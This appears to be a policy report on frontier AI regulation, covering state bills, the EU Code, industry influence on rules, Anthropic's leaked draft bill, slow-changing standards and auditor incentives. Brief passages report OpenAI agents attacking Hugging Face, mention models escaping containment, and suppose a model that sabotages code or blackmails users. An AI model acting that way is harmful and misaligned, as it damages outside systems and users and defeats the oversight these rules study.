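*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators in 2025. The most demanding approaches failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The table shows what happened to five of the more demanding ideas.

| Proposed duty or power | What happened to it |
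|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | Part of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; absent from the newer bills |
| Developers must not release a model that is too risky | Removed from New York's RAISE Act |
| Developers must hire independent evaluators | Removed from RAISE; added to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed; kept in Illinois |
| Developers must not retaliate against whistleblowers | Removed from RAISE; kept in California |
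| The attorney general can propose extending the law to smaller developers | Removed from SB 53 |

CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to independent evaluation in New York and suspects a political "lock-in effect." Once California settled on a version of SB 53 that most people could accept, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved toward it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan based the frontier section of a draft federal bill on the same version. Copying a finished compromise was easier than reopening the argument, so what California's legislators dropped in 2025 also affected people in other states.

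Six bills are a small sample, and only three have become law. Illinois, which kept the audits, is a significant exception. Resemblance to company practice also doesn't prove lobbying. CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution" among a small group of people who worked on several texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another and co-wrote the expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Largely the same companies gave their views on each text, because only a handful can afford to train frontier models.

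### Who took part in the drafting

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work on the Code, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. Model developers also got separate workshops with the chairs, which the Commission had announced in advance, explaining that the Code would apply to them. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that civil society had far fewer chances to make its case. The Commission answered that everyone could contribute equally through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops, though a regulator does need to hear from the companies that must implement its rules.

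The developers didn't get everything they wanted from this access. They argued that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The final Code kept both the requirement and the exemption for models similar to a safe one. It also excuses companies that can't find qualified evaluators.

Companies are also prominent in the committee that writes European standards for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that just over half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. Standards committees have always had many corporate members, partly because members usually pay their own expenses. A large company can send an engineer to meetings for three years, which few charities can afford.

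China publishes the names of the organizations that draft its AI standards. CSET's translation of GB/T 45654, the standard for generative AI services, lists 41 of them. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others include universities and state bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the annotation standard.

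Two of the 23, NetEase and RealAI, sell help with the filing process, so companies that profit from the test helped write it. A demanding, complicated standard would be good for their business, whereas DeepSeek would presumably prefer a simple one. The list doesn't show who argued for what. Probably none of them asked for the questions about "socialist core values", and a seat on a drafting committee gives a company much less power when the government has already decided the standard's purpose.

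Developers also shape a rule after it is final, by deciding what its terms mean. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Martino Lena points out that the Code specifies where developers must disclose something but mostly leaves them to define what is relevant. Her example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, and a refusal could mean that it was either unable or unwilling to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so the test would overstate the model's abilities rather than miss them. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower figure for an equally capable model. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of such decisions and require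 every developer to explain how it made each one.

### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the new laws. The document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that the EU's Code requires. It covers what OpenAI calls "baseline legal requirements". The company's older Preparedness Framework remains its main safety policy and, according to OpenAI, sometimes goes further than the law.

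TensorFeed, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic had done the same in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53 penalizes broken promises only if they are in the filed framework, so a cautious lawyer would keep the ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, promises 50 hours of outside testing in its filed framework and 200 in its voluntary policy, then does 60. It has broken a promise but probably hasn't violated SB 53's framework provision.

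OpenAI also has an innocent reason for keeping two documents. It wants its own policy to define risk differently from the statutes and to change as research advances, and legal definitions would make that harder.

As Marchetti notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, OpenAI removed manipulation from the risk categories of its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI included it as one of the four risks in the new legal document. But manipulation is the only one without severity tiers, while the others have three each. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release would work better than testing before it. That may well be right, since influence operations depend on what many people do with a model over time.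 So far, though, there is much clearer evidence that the rule has changed OpenAI's documents than that it has changed its practices.

### The White House accord

The largest American companies have also been making agreements directly with the Trump administration. In August 2026 they met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. The government kept the terms private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

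On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI publicly signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that this name refers to AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give the staff responsible for this enough power, accept independent audits, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

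Free-market analysts reacted more warmly. In the Cato Institute post *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path to self-regulation, though one that left questions unanswered.

The accord may not stay voluntary. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It could also gain some force without federal action, because the state laws require developers to address "industry-consensus best practices," and a document signed by six leading companies is good evidence of what those are. The companies would then be judged by a standard they had already agreed to.

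### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill is unusually good evidence of what a developer wants, because Anthropic wrote it without having to compromise with a legislature.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft applies to large developers, with thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to let independent evaluators assess them and their models periodically. The evaluators would report any imminent severe risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model for up to 45 days.

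The court could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds come from California's SB 53, where they help define which risks a company must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they limit when the government may stop a release, and the danger must also be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for planning may be much too high for deciding when to intervene.

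Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made the fullest case against it:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, with no license and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
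- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that nothing tells it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

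The developer would also be allowed to pay its evaluator, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out paying for a favorable result, but evaluators would still have a commercial reason to please the developer. Without breaking the rule, Larkfield could pay an evaluator $2 million regardless of its findings, receive a critical report, and hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

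Hashim also thought that parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that do AI research. These provisions would burden Anthropic, as would the evaluations, so the draft doesn't fit the theory that developers accept only rules that don't burden them. Anthropic seems to have been willing to accept outside scrutiny but not to give officials much discretion over how to respond to it. It had a particular reason to distrust them, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

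Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said that congressional offices had wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that the company was fixing details and didn't understand the main objection, that it had offered such a weak text even as a starting point. On December 7, chief executive Dario Amodei said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had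 gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

The request from Congress matters because legislators who want a bill on a technical subject often lack the staff to write one. A company that supplies a finished text saves them months of work, and later negotiations start from the company's wording, even if everyone means well.

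### How developers influence rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen with general-purpose AI in the United States. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals too much.

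| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers learn about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies |
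| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

The numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it affects the law. Still, the top entry, agenda-setting, fits the events of 2026 well, because it includes supplying the default standards and measurements that others then argue about. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, including limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. Both sides of this useful exchange were frontier developers, though an outsider would have struggled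 to make Kaplan's argument with the same authority.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that one of the industry's most common methods was to promote a story about regulation, usually that it stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. One of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, told the Scottish political magazine Holyrood that the team couldn't show that such attempts had caused citizens to lose influence. Most research on capture has this limit, because it is much easier to document lobbying than to know what the law would have been without it.

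In his case against a central AI regulator, Ball notes that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people work for companies with a stake in the answer. Ball adds that AI developers wouldn't be the only ones to try to capture the regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and a regulator that kept developers at a distance might end up serving one of these groups instead.

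### Expertise or self-interest?

Rules that look like company practice and company staff at the drafting meetings are to be expected whether legislators were deferring to expertise or giving in to pressure. The provisions they removed are better for telling the two apart. Deference should have led them to drop duties that well-informed outsiders also considered unworkable, and pressure to drop some that outsiders supported.

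The shutdown duty fits the first explanation. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Independent evaluation fits the second better, because California's own expert report proposed it in June 2025 and legislators still removed the requirement from SB 53. New York's removal of whistleblower protection is harder to explain, because CSIS describes the measure as widely accepted among researchers, highly effective and cheap.

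*AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, an independent assessment, concluded that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, while some said they supported weaker rules.

Established companies often welcome expensive rules because small competitors can't afford them. This form of capture is mostly absent from the state laws, because the revenue threshold in California, New York and Illinois spares small developers the main duties. The private review system of August 2026 looks more like it, since the largest companies helped settle rules that smaller ones couldn't read.

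The best test would be whether the law made any developer change its conduct. A law can do this even if it only requires what some companies already do. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law requiring all seven to do what those three did would add nothing new to industry practice, but four companies would still have to change. Legislators could therefore learn from developers without accepting the average developer's standards.

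Few such changes are visible so far, though OpenAI's new attention to manipulation is one, with the reservations above. Its most expensive recent change came instead after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No statute required that monitoring, though fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the decision.

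On this evidence, expertise explains fairly well why the laws use safety frameworks, and self-interest probably explains more of why the laws leave so much of their content to the companies. But a company that expects a new duty may start complying a year early, and the law will seem to have required nothing new of it. To detect this, researchers would need dated records of each company's testing, safety spending and delayed releases, starting before the bill appeared. They could also make a rough comparison between Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, and the companies that signed, although Meta differs from them in other ways too.

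Illinois should provide a clearer test in 2028, because its law requires yearly independent audits, which were not standard practice when it passed. If every developer passes the first audit without hiring anyone, spending much or delaying a release, the suspicion that the rules place no burden on incumbents will look stronger. If several have to rebuild their internal controls first, the law will have required more than they were already doing.

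## How hard is it to change a standard once it is written?

Changing a standard can take more than a decade, even when there is good evidence against the old rule and dropping it would save money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US federal agencies, advised against compulsory password changes in 2017, seven years after an experiment had shown how little they achieved. It did not prohibit them until 2025. A law requiring human feedback would probably be harder to undo, because developers would have hired raters and signed contracts to comply with it.

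### Why rules outlast their evidence

Amending a standard is slow even when nobody opposes it, because somebody has to notice the problem, draft new wording, consult the people affected and win a vote. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue from the history of the internet that early choices about a technology's design and governance can shape it for a long time. They want lawmakers to be able to change both the metric used for a legal threshold and its numerical value.

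A numerical threshold can go out of date even if its wording doesn't change. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the 2023 cost of a training run with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws, at roughly $100 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same threshold would cover a $12.5 million run by 2029.

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule also have reasons to defend it. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an official estimate that initial compliance with California's 2018 privacy law would cost about $55 billion. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has built its human-feedback process, which costs $1 million a year to run. A better method would cost $3 million to set up and $600,000 a year to run. The switch would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, so Larkfield has little financial reason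 to ask for a change in the law, even if the switch would make the public much safer. Requiring the old process may also keep out new competitors that haven't paid for one.

Auditors add to the delay. They learn to check the existing rule, and the easiest rules to check are often crude. An auditor can confirm in a minute that passwords expire every 90 days, but needs far more skill to judge whether a company would notice a stolen password. A company that drops the crude rule for something better may therefore fail its audit.

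Officials also fear blame. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, reports a complaint from the British Treasury that regulators who fear criticism turn to rigid rules, which leave them less discretion to be criticized for. Suppose an agency has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, whether or not staff must change their passwords regularly. If an official abolishes the requirement, the agency still has a 27% chance of a breach within three years, and if one happens, people will ask why the official removed a safeguard. If the requirement stays, few people will ask about the staff time it wastes.

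### Passwords that expired every 90 days

Compulsory password changes had a respectable mathematical basis. In 1985, a US Defense Department guideline gave the probability that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime as P = L × R / S, where L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per day, and S is the number of possible passwords. By this formula, halving a password's lifetime halves the risk. The guideline recommended a maximum lifetime of one year.

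NIST's 2004 guideline on electronic authentication, Special Publication 800-63, also covered the risk over a password's lifetime. It estimated password strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. An eight-character password that a user chose freely was rated at 18 bits. It was rated 6 bits higher if the system required capital letters and non-letter characters, which supposedly made it 64 times harder to guess.

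One of the guideline's security levels allowed an attacker at most a 1 in 16,384 (2^14) chance of guessing a password during its lifetime. That allowed 16 guesses at the simple password (2^18 divided by 2^14) and 1,024 at the complex one. If a login page let an attacker make ten guesses a day, the complex password would reach its limit after about 102 days. A security manager who did this calculation would have arrived at roughly the policy many offices adopted, which required complex passwords and made them expire every three months.

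William Burr, the guideline's lead author, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of this advice. He had wanted data on real passwords but found little, so he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. The 6-bit bonus for complexity rules was too generous because people tend to satisfy those rules in predictable ways, such as putting a capital at the start and a "1" or an exclamation mark at the end.

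The case for expiry assumed that a new password was unrelated to the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). The University of North Carolina gave them 51,141 scrambled passwords from about 10,000 closed accounts, whose owners had to change their password every three months. The researchers cracked about 60% of the passwords, which gave them an earlier password to work from in more than 7,700 accounts. They then wrote a program that tried the small edits people make, such as turning "tarheels#1" into "tArheels#1" or "tarheels#11", and checked whether it found the next password.

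The program guessed the new password in fewer than five tries for 17% of these accounts, few enough for an attacker to try on an ordinary login page. For 41%, an attacker who had the file of scrambled passwords could find the new password within three seconds.

The sample came from a single university, and it over-represented weak passwords because the researchers could study only accounts whose passwords they had cracked. Even so, most new passwords withstood both of these quick attacks, so expiry shut out some intruders. But an intruder can often copy files or install a backdoor on the first day, long before the password expires.

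Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) showed that the benefit of changing passwords regularly is modest, even if every new password is random. An attacker with time to try every possible password is certain to find one that never changes. If the password changes many times during the attack, the chance of success falls only to about 63% (1 − 1/e).

In June 2017 NIST revised its password guidance to say that organizations "should not" require regular changes or particular mixtures of characters. In NIST's vocabulary, "should not" discourages a practice without banning it. Organizations should instead compare new passwords with lists of common and stolen ones, and they still had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. The revision of summer 2025 changed "should not" to "shall not" for both practices and required at least 15 characters for a password used without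 a second check.

Other rulebooks changed at very different speeds. Britain's government security agency advised against regular password expiry in 2015, before NIST did. Microsoft removed the expiry rule from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, and Germany's federal cybersecurity office dropped its recommendation in 2020. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, which covers businesses that handle card data, kept its general 90-day rule until the old version was retired in March 2024. The new version still requires a change every 90 days for accounts that rely on a password alone, unless the company continuously analyzes the account's security. The June 2024 update kept that clause, fourteen years after the North Carolina experiment.

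Password expiry was a relatively easy requirement to change because few businesses depended on it for income, users hated it, and an administrator could turn it off in minutes. Rating firms and specialist auditors would defend a human-feedback requirement, and the evidence against it would probably be less clear.

### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union has had the opposite problem with the AI Act. Lawmakers wrote broad requirements for high-risk systems and left the details to harmonised standards, which took so long to write that lawmakers postponed the requirements.

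The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Euronews (2025) reported that April that the bodies expected the work to extend into 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless extended the deadline only to August 2025, and the bodies missed that deadline too.

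A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives some reasons why the standards take so long to write. They are the first of their kind and technically complex, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard before. Finished drafts then go through editing, consultation, votes and an assessment by the Commission.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. Two weeks earlier, the two bodies had paused new proposals that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the pause lasts until the public enquiry on the requested standards is over, even though some of the proposals met a real market need. A standard for a better oversight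 method, if proposed that autumn, might well have had to wait behind the overdue ones.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It wanted to delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, so that they would start once it confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available (SCL, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the member states replaced this conditional start with fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

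The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules for listed uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gives late standards as a reason. The delay is the full 16 months even if the standards are ready sooner. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Council's final approval on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

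Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. Progress has been slow so far. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others were still in development that month, and the Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

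The table sets these dates beside a leading model of the time.

| Date | European standards | A frontier model of the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards | GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | Standards bodies miss the first deadline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| October 2026 | First harmonised standard appears | GPT-6 Astra |
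| December 2027 | High-risk rules begin to apply | – |

The comparison is a little unfair, because these standards mostly concern systems such as hiring software, and good quality management doesn't change with every new model. But the first standard took 41 months. In May 2023, human comparisons were the usual approach to training. If work on a standard for training methods had begun then and taken as long, the standard would have appeared after developers had rebuilt most of the process.

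The delay may also keep old designs on sale. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new dates, it can go on selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company considering a major safety improvement would have to weigh the benefit against the cost of making the whole system comply with the law.

### Ways to keep a rule current

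Yoo quotes advice from Australia's Productivity Commission to regulate outcomes where possible, because technology-specific rules can quickly become outdated. If a law names a method, drafters can try to keep it up to date, but each way of doing so has its own weakness.

An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless the legislature renews it, so its defenders have to make the case for keeping it. But a busy legislature may renew the rule without looking at the evidence, or fail to renew a rule that nearly everyone wants. In July 2023, Congress let the federal security program for high-risk chemical plants lapse, although the House of Representatives had voted overwhelmingly to extend it.

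Scheduled reviews avoid an abrupt cutoff. The AI Act requires its list of banned practices to be kept under review, and the 2026 regulation added AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than two and a half years after the Act was published. However, the harm was obvious, and adding a ban is politically easier than removing a safeguard that has stopped working. The legislature can also ignore a review's findings or, as in California, limit the review to definitions.

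Delegated rulemaking lets an agency change the details without a new statute. The same European regulation tells the Commission to decide by August 2027 where the AI Act's requirements for products overlap with other safety laws that protect people equally well, so that companies needn't satisfy both. Delegated rulemaking is usually quicker than passing a law, but the Commission still has to consult experts, and EU law allows it to amend only "non-essential elements". If a statute made human feedback its central requirement, an agency under that limit might not be able to replace it. Agencies also face blame and lobbying, and may not have enough technical staff.

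Legal references to the "state of the art" stay current without amendment, but they can require very little if the whole field is doing badly. The European ban on intimate images partly solves this. When a system could foreseeably produce such images, its provider needs safeguards that both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A regulator still has to decide what counts as sufficiently unlikely. The regulation lists refusal training as one possible safeguard alongside content filters and limits on use, so a provider can replace it with something better.

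A clause allowing an equivalent method lets a company use its own method instead of the named one if it can prove that its own works as well. As with Europe's harmonised standards, the company proposing the new method has to pay for the proof. Equivalence is also hard to define when the methods do different things. An auditor can compare two ways of collecting human judgments fairly easily, but it is much less clear how to compare human feedback with a restriction on which files an agent can open.

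Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Regulators would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure, and would closely supervise how they do it. As safety practices matured, regulators would replace some principles with specific rules. Schuett and colleagues base this on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

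They acknowledge that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, and they urge governments to build up their regulators quickly. Another danger is delay. The EU's AI Act also began with broad requirements, and lawmakers postponed them when the details came late. A principle that can't be applied until someone writes the details is in effect a delayed rule. To avoid this, a regulator would need the staff and legal power to enforce the principle from the first day, and companies would have to accept some uncertainty about what it means.

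### Rules that wait for automation

In a paper for the think tank LawAI, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger". The legislature would pass a rule now, but the rule would take effect only when AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply.

Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who, without permission, exports the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of an AI that makes it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. Checking whether a model falls under such a law now depends heavily on human experts, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met these conditions:

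- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does.
- Every company under the law can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a clear summary for a person to review.

The figures are placeholders, but they show why the human review matters. If five models in 1,000 are dangerous, a test with 1% error rates will flag about ten harmless models along with the five dangerous ones, so two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

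O'Keefe and Frazier expect that passing the law early would encourage companies to build the test, because they would know a market was coming. They also concede that a dangerous ability could emerge before the test is ready, in which case the rule would start too late. The savings from automation are also hard to define and measure, and someone might use the test as a training signal to build the kind of model it is meant to detect. Companies opposed to the rule would have a strong incentive to persuade the Secretary that the test wasn't ready.

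The Commission proposed a similar trigger, starting the high-risk rules once standards were available, but European lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around than an official's decision that a tool is good enough, because nobody knows when that decision will come.

The trigger suits some oversight methods much better than others. A law requiring 100,000 human comparisons might never meet its own trigger, because the human work is the point of the requirement. The law could meet its trigger if it instead required a certain result and let developers use AI to achieve and demonstrate it.

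### Redrafting a clause that requires RLHF

The imaginary statute that Larkfield has to follow could read like this:

> A frontier developer shall train each model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using at least 100,000 human comparisons, before releasing it.

This clause states no aim, so nobody can tell whether a different method would serve it. A better version might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall train it to refuse help with the harms in Schedule A and to stay within the permissions its users give it. This applies to every use the developer can reasonably foresee, including use as an agent. A developer that follows the human-feedback procedure in Schedule B meets these requirements, unless evidence about the particular model shows otherwise. A developer may use another method if its model does at least as well as a model trained under Schedule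 B. The regulator shall choose the tests, and the developer shall not train on them. Schedule B expires after two years unless the regulator publishes evidence that the procedure still works on current models.

The second paragraph gives a small developer a known way to comply, but the protection ends if the model turns out to sabotage code or blackmail its users. The third would allow the better method that Larkfield's researchers found. The fourth avoids the usual problem with expiry dates because only the accepted method expires, so developers still have to meet the aim if the regulator does nothing.

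All of this makes it harder for Larkfield to know whether it has complied. It can confirm that it meets the original clause by counting its comparisons, but under the new one it has to predict whether the regulator will consider its model good enough.

Showing that a new method works "at least as well" is especially difficult. Suppose a model trained under Schedule B gives a harmful answer to 2% of test prompts, and Larkfield's new method is exactly as good. If each model answers 1,000 prompts, chance alone could easily make their rates differ by a percentage point. Larkfield would need about 9,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that its model is no more than half a point worse. Running the prompts is easy, but grading the answers reliably is harder, particularly if people and AI judges miss the same mistakes.

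Larkfield would also need a model trained under Schedule B to compare with its own. Training a second frontier model would be far too expensive. Larkfield could train two small models instead, but the results might not carry over to a large one. The regulator could publish scores from other companies' models, but those models would differ from Larkfield's in much more than their training method.

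The named method could therefore survive as the cheap option, because only the richest developers could afford to prove that another method works. The regulator could address this by adding each approved alternative to Schedule B, so that other companies can use it without repeating the proof. But the first company would then pay for evidence that helps its competitors and have to reveal how its method works.

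A deadline would restore some certainty, because Larkfield could plan its release if the regulator had to answer within, say, 60 days. The statute would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Whenever the regulator was short of staff, automatic approval would let an untested method through, and automatic refusal would keep Larkfield on RLHF.

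## When do required safety processes keep their substance?

Even the redrafted clause would achieve little unless somebody checked Larkfield's model honestly and a bad result had consequences. The best evidence on how to get honest checks comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, among other things, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

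### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. The High Court created the system with several safeguards. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

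*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards largely failed. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure again at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

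The experiment covered 473 factories. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them came under different rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they found.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

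Under these rules, only about 5% of readings falsely showed compliance. The factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe an auditor it didn't choose. An auditor can also still win business by being known as lenient if factories are free to replace their auditors.

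The regulator was also willing to punish. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of these factories, so their owners had reason to fear an honest report. With a weaker regulator, the reports might have improved while the air stayed just as dirty.

### When companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks instead of audits, so the evidence on self-regulation is more relevant there. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to learn which of those that had committed to police themselves followed through.

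Sites were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

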